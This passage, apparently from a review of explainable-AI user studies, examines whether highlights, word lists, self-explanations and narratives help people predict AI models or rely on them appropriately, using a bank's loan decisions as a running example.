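The "linear copy" is a model that adds up weights for the individual words in a review. Arora and colleagues trained it to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other reviews. The word lists show the 20 words that count most towards each verdict in the linear copy.

None of the highlights or lists significantly improved the predictions. But participants who had practised with the word lists changed the model's classification of 32% of the test reviews, compared with 12% for people who had practised without help. They could do this once they knew a few words that made the model more likely to classify a review as fake, but to predict the classification they would have had to weigh all the words against each other.

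The lists also described the general pattern in the model's decisions directly. Each LIME explanation covers only one decision, so participants have to work out the pattern from many of them. A loan officer might similarly learn more from a one-page list of the entries that usually affect the model's decisions than from a month of reading shaded forms.

Participants paid attention to the highlights. With LIME, more than half of the first edits were to words in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review, but edits to those words reduced the model's confidence less than edits guided by the other highlights. But unfaithful highlights can't be the only problem. Arora and colleagues also tested a classifier that was itself a weighted sum of words, and highlighted the words according to their true weights, so the highlights were faithful. Participants still predicted the classifier correctly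 only 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% without highlights.

Technical training may not solve this problem either. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested people with machine-learning experience on two image classifiers. One detected trains and buses. The other, trained on mislabelled photographs, detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples, then judged which classifier was more likely to be right about each of 12 photographs. In a separate task, they predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change the train-and-bus detector's output.

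Some participants saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps, and others saw an artificial "oracle" map that followed a simple rule and nearly gave away the answer. Even with the oracle map, accuracy rose only from 68% to 76% on choosing a classifier and from 57% to 68% on the blurred photographs. Neither gain was statistically significant, but both might still be real, because the reported percentages are consistent with groups of only six people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

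The participants' written descriptions suggest that maps can both help and distract. When choosing between classifiers, 42% of those with oracle maps mentioned that one classifier mistook other vehicles for trains or buses, compared with 17% of those without maps. The blurring task had a simple pattern in which blurring didn't change the classifier's output if it had detected no train or bus in the original photograph. Of the participants without maps, 83% described this pattern, but only 13% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. One person with a Grad-CAM map thought the classifier had trouble with vehicles at certain angles.

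A larger study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), tested highlights from attribution methods on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. How much a given method helped also varied widely between scenarios, so a bank can't assume that a method that worked on photographs or film reviews will work on its forms.

### Written reasons raise confidence more than accuracy

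People find a written explanation easier to read than a saliency map, but it may not let them predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* with GPT-4, a 2023 model, and 28 student volunteers. Most of the students used language models often, but only two knew much about explainable AI.

GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. For example, it said no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The students then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, such as whether the Oscars would work if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and later with it. The explanation was either a chain of thought or one given after the answer. For each prediction, students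 chose yes or no even if they were unsure, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a sentence or so on how they had decided.

With explanations, the students' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth describe the gain in accuracy as modest, but it may not be a gain at all. The reported counts imply between 350 and 700 predictions in each phase. Taking the larger number and treating the predictions as independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

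$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.614 \times 0.386}{700} + \frac{0.634 \times 0.366}{700}} \approx 0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points. With 350 predictions it is about 7 points. The observed gain of 2 points is well within both.

The instructions suggest that the same students predicted the same items in both phases, which would narrow the margin of error. Even then, the gain would be distinguishable from chance only if fewer than about 7% of the 700 predictions had changed between phases. So the experiment doesn't show that the explanations improved prediction, although it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

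Confidence increased much more than accuracy, which is worrying for the bank because a loan officer in the same position would feel far surer of her predictions and still be wrong more than a third of the time. The instructions may have contributed to this effect, because one line described the explanation as the model's reasoning for the follow-up question, although the example showed its reasoning for the original one. Students who believed that line would have had good reason to feel confident.

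The results varied with the type of follow-up question. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the follow-up added relevant facts to the original question, but fell from 56% to 54% on follow-ups written by GPT-3.5. On questions that changed a condition, like the one about modified Oscars, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Hong and Roth based each figure on at most 100 predictions, so the differences could be due to chance.

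The students' comments indicate that explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant reasoned from this that few students in the United States are guaranteed lunch at school. When the follow-up was nearly the same as the original question, students had usually already guessed correctly, and the explanation could only confirm their guess.

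Explanations were less useful when the follow-up changed something they didn't cover. One GPT-4 explanation described what would happen "if all conditions align". The follow-up changed a condition, and the participant couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800. Vivid but irrelevant details could also mislead people. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive explanation can lead someone to replace a correct guess with a wrong one.

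### Why the language-model judges gained more

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to two language models, which they call judges. Explanations raised the average accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 30 percentage points and that of GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, by about 15. The students gained 2 points, which suggests that language models benefit far more from explanations than people do.

However, much of the difference comes from the scoring. The students had to choose yes or no, so a blind guess had a 50% chance of being right. The judges could say they couldn't guess, and Hong and Roth counted this as wrong. Explanations made the judges more willing to guess, which raised their scores even where their guesses were no more accurate.

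The table shows this for GPT-4's chains of thought and follow-up questions that GPT-4 had also written.

| Judge | Share guessed, without → with | Accuracy when guessing | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.6% → 91.4% | 84.3% → 88.2% | 47.6% → 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% → 91.9% | 86.0% → 88.1% | 66.0% → 80.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo appears to gain 33 points. If its accuracy when guessing had stayed at 84.3%, guessing more often would still have added about 29 of those points. A fairer comparison would replace each declined guess with a coin toss. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy would then rise by 16 points, from about 69% to 85%, and GPT-4.1's gain would shrink from 15 points to about 7.

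Those gains are still larger than the students' one-point gain on this type of question, so the scoring doesn't fully explain the difference. The judges may have used the text more thoroughly, or may have shared knowledge and habits with the model they were predicting. The explanations also made the judges less likely to assume that the model's second answer would match its first. This effect was often strongest when the first answer was wrong.

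On items that both the judges and the students had predicted, their yes-or-no answers matched only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. These judges were therefore poor substitutes for human readers, at least on this task, and a large improvement in a judge's predictions is weak evidence that an explanation will help a person.

The judges gained about as much from after-the-fact explanations as from chains of thought. Chains of thought were far more useful in Hong and Roth's later experiment, but the reader in that experiment didn't have the passage that the questions were about. The questions in the earlier experiment had no passage, so its result fits the suspicion that chains of thought helped more in the later one largely because they supplied the missing text.

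### Words and charts from the same scores

Very few experiments show the same people both forms of explanation. The best known is reported in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a system called XAIStories. The system gives GPT-4 a model's input, its output and an explanation such as a table of SHAP scores, and asks for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model might have produced that output. The story puts attribution scores into words, so the experiment compares two ways of presenting the same kind of scores.

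In the test of understanding, 68 people without data-science training played the role of bank employees. They answered four questions about a model that assessed loan applicants, once with a SHAP chart and once with a story.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary explains this person's assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two entries affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
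| Which statement matches the story or chart? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you accept this applicant? (share agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Martens and colleagues conclude that stories help people understand AI decisions. The 50-point difference on the question about summaries is too large to be chance, but that question suited the stories unusually well. GPT-4's instructions required each story to end with a summary, so participants who read a story could match one summary to another, while those who read the chart had to compose their own. Having a summary helps anyone who needs the gist of a decision, but this result doesn't show that they can predict the next one.

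The question about changing two entries comes closest to a prediction test. Martens and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, but they tested only whether stories did better. Testing for a difference in either direction would give about 0.06, so the result is suggestive at best. The two formats did not differ reliably on matching statements. On the last question, people agreed with the model less than half the time in both formats, though they were free to disagree with it.

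Each of the eight questions was about a different applicant, so some of the differences may be due to easier cases rather than better explanations. Participants also took about 11% longer to answer when given stories. And a reader can answer such questions correctly even if the story contains mistakes. In one example from Martens and colleagues, the form lists the applicant as renting his home, but GPT-4 wrote that he lived in his own house.

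*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared highlighted words with language-model narratives by giving 166 people both kinds of explanation for possibly fake reviews. The narratives were designed around how people think about such reviews, while the highlights came from an existing tool used as the baseline, so any advantage for the narratives could come from the extra design work. The study's stated aim is to compare the two for this task, not to show that either is better in general.

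Other experiments allow only indirect comparisons. Anchor's if-then rules are easy to put into a sentence. Hase and Bansal found that they improved people's accuracy at predicting the model by 5 points on census records, compared with 11 for LIME's weights. Each figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Marusich and colleagues tested narratives on 320 people, but they measured the quality of participants' decisions and had no group with highlights.

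The two direct comparisons also lacked a group that saw no explanation. If people who read a story predict the model's decisions better than people who see a chart, the story may have helped, or the chart may have confused people who, with no explanation, would have done as well as the story readers.

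## Experiments on decisions made with AI advice

A loan officer who can predict that a model will refuse an application still has to decide whether to accept that refusal. In an advice experiment, participants see a case, an AI system's recommendation and sometimes an explanation, and then make the decision themselves. The researchers know the correct answer to each case, so they can count how often participants decide correctly with each kind of explanation.

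### Equal accuracy, unequal reliance

A good explanation should lead the officer to accept more of the model's correct recommendations and fewer of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy combines the two:

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-w).$$

Here $p$ is the share of recommendations that are correct, $a$ is the share of correct ones she accepts, and $w$ is the share of wrong ones she accepts.

Suppose a person receives 100 recommendations from a model, and 70 are correct. Without explanations, she accepts 60 of the 70 correct ones and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones, so she makes 80 right decisions. With fluent explanations, she accepts 68 correct ones and rejects 12 wrong ones, which again makes 80, but she now accepts 60% of the wrong recommendations instead of 33%. If the model later deteriorated until only half of its recommendations were correct, and she kept accepting correct and wrong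 ones at the same rates, she would make about 76 right decisions in 100 without explanations and about 69 with them.

Accepting a wrong recommendation isn't always a mistake in reasoning. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should compare a decision with the best one available given what the participant knew, not with how things turned out. For example, an officer who knows only that the model is right 70% of the time does best to accept every recommendation, even though 30% of those decisions will be wrong. Of the 39 recent studies they found that criticised people's decisions with AI advice, only 10 had given participants enough information to justify the criticism. Researchers can still compare how often people accept the same wrong advice when it comes with different explanations.

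These experiments also need a group that receives the advice without an explanation. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), 300 online workers judged either people's incomes from census records or whether defendants would reoffend. Some worked alone, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw the prediction with an if-then rule produced by Anchor. On the census records, the prediction made people more accurate, but adding the rule made no significant difference. On the defendants, the three groups did not differ significantly. The rule also didn't significantly help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Without the prediction-only group, the rule would have seemed to help people judge incomes, when most of the benefit came from the prediction.

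### Text and saliency maps on chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) directly compared written explanations with highlights. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students, mainly from Britain and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a saliency map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was correct for 70% of the images. Participants then rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

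The participants believed that each condition used a different AI model, but all the advice came from the same image classifier. Grad-CAM produced the maps. After the classifier chose a finding, a text generator attached to it wrote the explanation. The generator was trained on explanations in radiologists' reports, so it wrote in their style. This was a small specialised system, not one of today's general-purpose models.

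Three radiologists judged whether each piece of advice was correct and rated the content of each explanation from 1 to 7. The ratings measured clinical accuracy, not faithfulness to the classifier. An explanation can be accurate even when the advice is wrong, for example if it correctly describes a cloudy patch in the left lung that the classifier has mistaken for pneumonia.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only text than with a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They agreed with 67.3% of all advice when they saw only text, versus an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This extra agreement raised accuracy when the advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong, so it had little effect on overall accuracy.

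### When good content supports bad advice

Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating into those with better and worse content. Combining this split with whether the advice was correct gives four situations.

| Advice | Content of the explanation | Likely effect on the reader | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Better | Supports the right decision | Pneumonia |
| Correct | Worse | Casts doubt on good advice | Aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) |
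| Wrong | Better | Makes the error believable | Bleeding in the air sacs |
| Wrong | Worse | Exposes the error | Partial collapse of a lung |

Explanations were most useful when their quality matched that of the advice, as in the first and last rows. In those cases, participants were 7.1 percentage points more accurate with both text and a map than with text alone, 4.5 points more accurate than with a map alone and 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. Estimated accuracy was 76.5% with text alone, which implies about 77% with no explanation, 79% with a map alone and 84% with both. Elsewhere, Kayser and colleagues give the gain from using both as 4.3 points, but they don't explain why this figure differs.

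In the other two rows, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with a map than with no explanation. It was 3.9 points lower with both forms, although that difference could be due to chance. A map over the wrong area made people doubt correct advice, and a map over a real abnormality made a wrong diagnosis seem correct.

Participants with text explanations responded less to the quality of the content. When the advice was correct but the content was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate than those with maps, because they agreed anyway. When the advice was wrong but the content was good, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the advice than participants who saw no explanation. This last difference is the clearest evidence that text increased over-reliance compared with advice alone, since the 6.2- and 7.3-point differences are only between text and the other kinds of explanation.

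Some of these effects were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of using both forms of explanation when their quality matched the advice remained significant. The differences between text and the other explanations on wrong advice were significant only at the 5% level before the correction, so they are less certain. The radiologists who set the correct answers agreed only moderately, even after the researchers had removed the most disputed images.

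### Why a map might make people more cautious about text

Kayser and colleagues suggest that people trusted the text because it sounded assertive or human. They didn't test this by varying the tone of the explanations, but it is a reasonable guess, because a generator trained on radiologists' reports will sound like a radiologist whether or not the classifier is right. Participants also thought the system with text was more accurate than the one with maps, although the advice in both came from the same classifier.

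A map's errors can be easy to see. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the map highlights the right shoulder, a doctor has an obvious reason to look again. The participants' ratings offer some support for this. When they correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated less accurate maps as more useful, presumably because a bad map had helped them notice the error. Ratings of text, alone or with a map, did not follow this pattern.

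The additional caution took almost no time. Participants spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray with advice alone, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Adding a map to text added only about a third of a second, which could be due to chance. This is consistent with doctors quickly checking one explanation against the other, but response times can't show where they looked or what they compared.

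### Answers that readers could check on the page

The doctors could see the evidence but might not have known how to interpret it. The task in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) required only reading. The 136 online volunteers received questions about passages of 125 to 175 words, each with an answer and, in most conditions, an explanation, and judged whether the answer was correct. BERT had produced most of the answers and people had written the rest, but participants believed that all came from an AI system. Each participant judged four correct and four wrong answers, and every explanation supported the answer it accompanied.

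Participants accepted 95% of the correct answers (515 of 544), but also 48% of the wrong ones (261 of 544). The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. The highlight and text conditions used different questions, so the table gives a separate no-explanation figure for each.

| Explanation | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| **Highlight questions:** no explanation | 79% |
| Integrated Gradients | 81% |
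| Conservative LRP, another attribution method | 73% |
| Words highlighted by people | 72% |
| The answer itself highlighted | 72% |
| **Text questions:** no explanation | 73% |
| Explanation written by a person | 77% |
| Explanation written by ChatGPT | 68% |
| Sentence copied or paraphrased from the passage | 68% |

Each condition had only 15 or 16 participants. Even if one treats all their answers as independent, the margin of error for a difference between two conditions is about 11 points, so the experiment could have missed a useful or harmful effect. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that it was too small. The experiment also can't show whether text or highlights work better, because the text questions were harder even without explanations.

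ChatGPT was explaining BERT's decisions here, not its own. It was told to explain why BERT's answer was correct, even when it was wrong, so readers trying to detect errors got arguments for accepting them.

Highlights can do the same without adding any words. One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The right answer was "Khagan", but BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the highlight marked "posthumously declared" in the passage. He was indeed declared the founder after his death, so the highlight marked real evidence for a true statement that did not answer the question.

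Pafla and colleagues call this a dilemma, because an explanation that makes correct answers easier to accept can do the same for wrong ones. Participants took longer with Integrated Gradients than with highlights made by people, and the researchers speculate that unhelpful highlights led participants to read the passage more carefully. More careful reading might explain the 81% score, but that score was not reliably different from 79%.

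Outside evidence may be safer to rely on than a model's own explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers check facts. Some had passages found by a search system, and others had a language model's explanation of whether a claim was true. People relied too much on the language model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues conclude that explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the passages, especially when mistakes are costly. Retrieved passages can contradict a model's mistake, which an explanation written to justify its verdict usually repeats.

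### Narratives from newer language models

Language models now write much more fluent explanations than the X-ray system did, but this has not solved the problem. Marusich and colleagues published an experiment in May 2026 in which 320 people saw GPT-4o's predictions of students' results or people's incomes. The predictions appeared either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive narrative written by the model. Each person made 20 decisions and learned the correct answer after each one.

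The narratives made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral narratives than with no narrative. The evidence for a similar increase with moderately persuasive narratives was weaker. Extreme persuasion did not increase agreement further, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so more agreement with it should have made people slightly more accurate. If people had accepted both correct and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, they would have gained 3.5 points of accuracy from the correct predictions and lost 1.5 from the wrong ones, a net gain of 2 points. An experiment with 80 people per condition could easily miss a gain of that size. But a follow-up analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests that much of the additional agreement was with wrong predictions,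 which would cancel the gain. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs to be repeated.

About 30% of participants were more accurate than GPT-4o when they saw only its predictions, compared with 31% with neutral narratives. The share was 23% with moderately persuasive narratives and 24% with extremely persuasive ones, but these differences could be due to chance. People took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive narratives but were no more accurate.

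Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) report a more alarming result from the same month in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but none of their five experiments used people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives that turned SHAP scores into prose to explain forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. The same two models also made all 2,730 judgements. They had the scores whether or not they received a narrative, so the experiments tested what the prose added to the numbers.

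| Task for the judge | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change if the inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier forecasts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast based on false inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

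Only the last difference was statistically significant. For that test, Lukassen and colleagues changed the household's past consumption so that winter weeks looked unusually low and summer weeks unusually high. The model then made forecasts from these false figures, and the judges assessed whether each forecast was reliable. The narratives described the resulting scores as though nothing were wrong, and with them the judges caught half as many bad forecasts. On the real data, the narratives raised the share of forecasts that judges correctly called reliable from 95.0% to 98.3%.

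The second experiment also included a placebo, a narrative about a different week. Accuracy with the placebo was 45.8%, and the judges' confidence did not differ significantly from when they had the right narrative. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text made the judges more confident. However, their first experiment also compared scores alone with scores plus the right narrative, and confidence did not increase significantly.

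They suspect that people would be even more susceptible to fluent text, but language-model judges can be poor substitutes for people, as they were in Hong and Roth's prediction test. The electricity experiments are better evidence about systems in which one language model reviews another's explanations than about people. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that such systems should warn about unusual inputs separately from the narrative, preferably before it. A bank could warn its loan officers in the same way, using a simple test of whether an application resembles those in the training data.

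### Does the explanation make the advice cheaper to check?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a general reason for these disappointing results. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify whether the advice is correct, so describing how the model reasoned isn't enough. It also argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the form of explanation, so most explanations can't help much.

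Finding the way out of a maze can take minutes, but checking whether a suggested route hits a wall takes seconds. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and her co-authors (2022) used mazes in five experiments with a total of 731 people and a simulated AI adviser. Over-reliance depended on how difficult the maze was, how difficult the explanation was to use, and how much money people could earn. They argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit, and that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the benefit justifies the effort.

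In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

$$q\,d\,L > c,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check would reveal the error, $L$ is the loss from accepting wrong advice and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose 30% of the model's recommendations are wrong, a check catches half of these errors, and each error costs the bank $2,000. A check is then worth $300 on average, so the officer should make it if it takes an hour of her time. If she bears none of the loss herself and has a queue of applicants, she may skip it anyway.

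An explanation can reduce $c$ by showing her where to look, or increase $d$ by giving her something specific to test. But fluent prose may make her underestimate $q$ and skip worthwhile checks. Without an effect like this, the account could not explain why text sometimes increases over-reliance, because an explanation that was merely useless for checking would leave her no worse off than advice alone.

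Explanations did not improve judgements about income, exam results and reoffending, which fits the account well. A participant can check that a student missed two classes, but cannot use a rule or narrative to verify that he will fail. The fact-checking result also fits, because people can compare a retrieved passage with the claim.

The results from the passages about Genghis Khan and other subjects are harder to reconcile with this account. Checking was easy, yet people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, and highlighting the answer's location didn't help. Perhaps the passages were so short that a highlight saved hardly any effort, or people had little reason to make even a small effort, since the bonus was only 50 pence and required eight correct judgements out of eight. Both are plausible, but they also show how easily the account can be adjusted after the fact to fit a failure.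 To test it properly, researchers would have to measure the effort of checking before they saw how people used the explanations, as the maze experiments tried to do by varying the difficulty and the pay.

The X-ray results suggest that highlights have a limited advantage. When the advice was wrong, doctors made fewer errors with maps than with text, and the maps marked something they could inspect. But maps made doctors less accurate when the marked abnormality was real and the diagnosis was wrong, because seeing a cloudy patch doesn't establish what caused it. Doctors did best with both, perhaps because the text described what they should find and the map showed where to look.

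A written explanation can point to evidence that people can check, just as a highlight can. If the bank's model highlights an applicant's debts of $20,000, the officer can compare that entry with the applicant's bank statement and discover that someone typed an extra zero. A sentence naming the entry and the page of the statement would allow the same check. Neither would show whether a person who really owes $20,000 will repay the loan.

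## Experiments on length and detail

A loan officer with a queue of applicants would probably rather read a one-sentence explanation than a page-long one, but whether the shorter one helps her more depends on what the bank left out.

The bank can shorten or simplify an explanation in four ways. It can say the same things in fewer words. It can name fewer causes, such as the debts but not the late payments. It can choose simpler words, such as "you owe too much for your income" instead of "your debt-to-income ratio exceeds our threshold", although this makes the letter a word longer. Or it can use a simpler model, which leaves less to explain.

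The strongest evidence is for using a simpler model. People predict a small model's output more accurately if they can see how it works, though this doesn't make them better at noticing its mistakes. Explanations that name fewer causes seem to leave people with a poorer understanding of the system, but the main study of this had only 17 participants. Shorter text takes less time to read, but there is little evidence that it improves understanding. None of the experiments below tested simpler words separately.

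### One refusal at three lengths

Suppose the bank uses the scorecard described earlier, on which the woman scores 25 points and needs 50. The bank could send her one sentence:

"We refused your application because your existing debts are high for your income."

It could write a paragraph:

"We refused your application because your debts are more than 40% of your income, you made two late payments in the past year and you have been in your job for only four months. Reducing your debts would not have been enough on its own."

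Or it could give the full list of factors:

"You started with 80 points. We took off 20 because your debts are more than 40% of your income, 10 for each of your two late payments, and 15 because you have been in your job for less than a year. That left 25, and approval requires 50. We used no other information."

The table shows what she can work out from each letter.

| Would she be approved with... | Sentence | Paragraph | Full list |
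|---|---|---|---|
| debts below 40% of income? | Can't tell | No | No (45 points) |
| no late payments? | Can't tell | Can't tell | No (45 points) |
| debts below 40% and a year in the job? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Yes (60 points) |
| debts below 40% and only one late payment? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Yes (55 points) |
| a different postcode? | Can't tell | Can't tell | No (25 points) |

The one-sentence letter doesn't answer the first question and even suggests the wrong answer. Another short letter, "You would pass with debts below 40% of income and a year in this job", is only two words longer and answers the third question exactly, although it doesn't mention the late payments. A short explanation is useful if it happens to contain the fact the applicant needs.

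The full list is manageable here because the scorecard has only three penalties. Small and colleagues would worry about information overload for a model with thirty entries, since readers can easily overlook the most important part of an exhaustive text. Mayne and colleagues' language-model readers may have done so with long chains of thought.

### What a longer list of rules costs the reader

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much slower and less accurate people become when an explanation gets longer or more complicated. They recruited 900 online workers for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take a long break partway through. The explanations were lists of rules about invented aliens, such as what food an alien wants if it is grumpy on a rainy day, so nobody could answer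 from prior knowledge. Three experiments used recipes and three used medicines. Participants chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked one they were given, or said whether changing one fact would change the answer.

The rules had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line ended in 2 or 5 options. In other experiments, Lage and colleagues varied how many new concepts the rules introduced (1, 3 or 5). They either defined each concept on its own line and referred to it by name, or wrote out its full meaning wherever it was needed. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to reach a correct answer.

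| Change to the explanation | Medicines (seconds) | Recipes (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more option at the end of each line | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. The two effects of concepts were statistically significant for both medicines and recipes. The effects of length were significant in only one setting. Lage and colleagues write that it was recipes, but their regression results suggest it was medicines.

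None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. This doesn't show that length is harmless, because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, so participants could take longer over a difficult list. In pilot tests, participants with a time limit made many more mistakes. A loan officer with a queue may work under similar time pressure.

The bank can still learn from the sizes of the effects. Adding a line slowed readers by about a second, while adding a term they had to learn slowed them by six. A letter that defines "debt-to-income ratio" and "delinquency" and then reuses those terms may therefore be slower to read than a longer one that explains them each time. This is the closest these experiments come to testing simpler words, though the aliens' concepts were new to everyone and not especially difficult.

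What-if questions, which asked people to judge the effect of a changed fact, were also the hardest. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to choose a recommendation, and they were less accurate. An applicant who has the full list of points still has to work out the effect of a change herself.

### A smaller model is easier to predict

The longer lists in Lage and colleagues' experiments also described more complicated systems, so the results can't show whether the length of the text or the complexity of the rules slowed people down. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by keeping the predictions the same and changing only how they presented the model. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's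 help. The model used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, for some participants and eight for others. Some participants could see how much each input added to the price, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the prediction.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The two models were almost equally accurate, so the simpler one gave up very little.

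In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict before seeing its answer. Those who could see the two-input model guessed best, by a clear margin. But people who saw all eight weights guessed worse than people who saw none, so showing the model didn't help by itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned that comparison, but the second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

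Being able to predict the model did not help people use it better. They followed the visible two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input one, although they would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting its predictions unchanged.

In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights also corrected a large error less than people who couldn't. Both models priced a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because they counted the bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms. The difference between the groups disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before learning anything about the model.

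Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. With the warning, people who could see the weights did not differ significantly from people who couldn't. Without it, people who could see the weights did worse, as before. All the models in this experiment had only two inputs, so a long list cannot have caused the distraction. Cutting a loan explanation from thirty entries to two may help the officer predict the model, but she would still need a separate warning when an application is unusual. The bank could also ask for her own judgement first, as in the third experiment.

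### Leaving out causes

Each apartment model was either fully visible or fully hidden, so nobody received a partial account. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested partial accounts on 17 people with no background in computer science. The researchers distinguished two ways to simplify an explanation: reducing its soundness (how truthfully each part describes the system) and reducing its completeness (how much of the system it covers).

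The system recommended songs by finding listeners with similar taste, taking songs by artists those listeners liked, and using 100 small decision trees to pick among them. The soundest explanation showed a sample of the actual trees. A less sound version showed one tree that imitated their decisions, and the least sound used a rule about a single feature, such as loudness. The most complete explanations included a diagram of the whole process, the system's confidence and all 15 similar listeners. The least complete showed five listeners and left out the diagram and the confidence.

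After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had recommended it. Kulesza and colleagues then scored each participant's understanding from 0 to 10 by counting correct and incorrect statements.

| Explanation | Understanding | Trust in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Three of the four highest scores | Mostly high |
| Medium on both | Mostly among the lowest | Between the extremes |
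| Sound but incomplete | Among the lowest | Higher than for the unsound version |
| Complete but unsound | Second-highest average | The three lowest ratings |

The fullest explanations produced the best understanding, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected them to overwhelm people and the medium version to offer the best balance. Participants with the more complete versions also thought the effort more worthwhile. The single-feature rule mainly reduced trust. One participant could not see why it kept using loudness and never used energy.

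Each group had only four or five people, so one unusually keen participant could change the ranking. The sessions also lasted up to two hours, with a researcher asking questions throughout, and few applicants would study a refusal letter that closely. Even so, every participant at some point assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, despite having a sheet listing all its inputs. The loan applicant might likewise read "We used no other information" and still suspect that the system had used her postcode.

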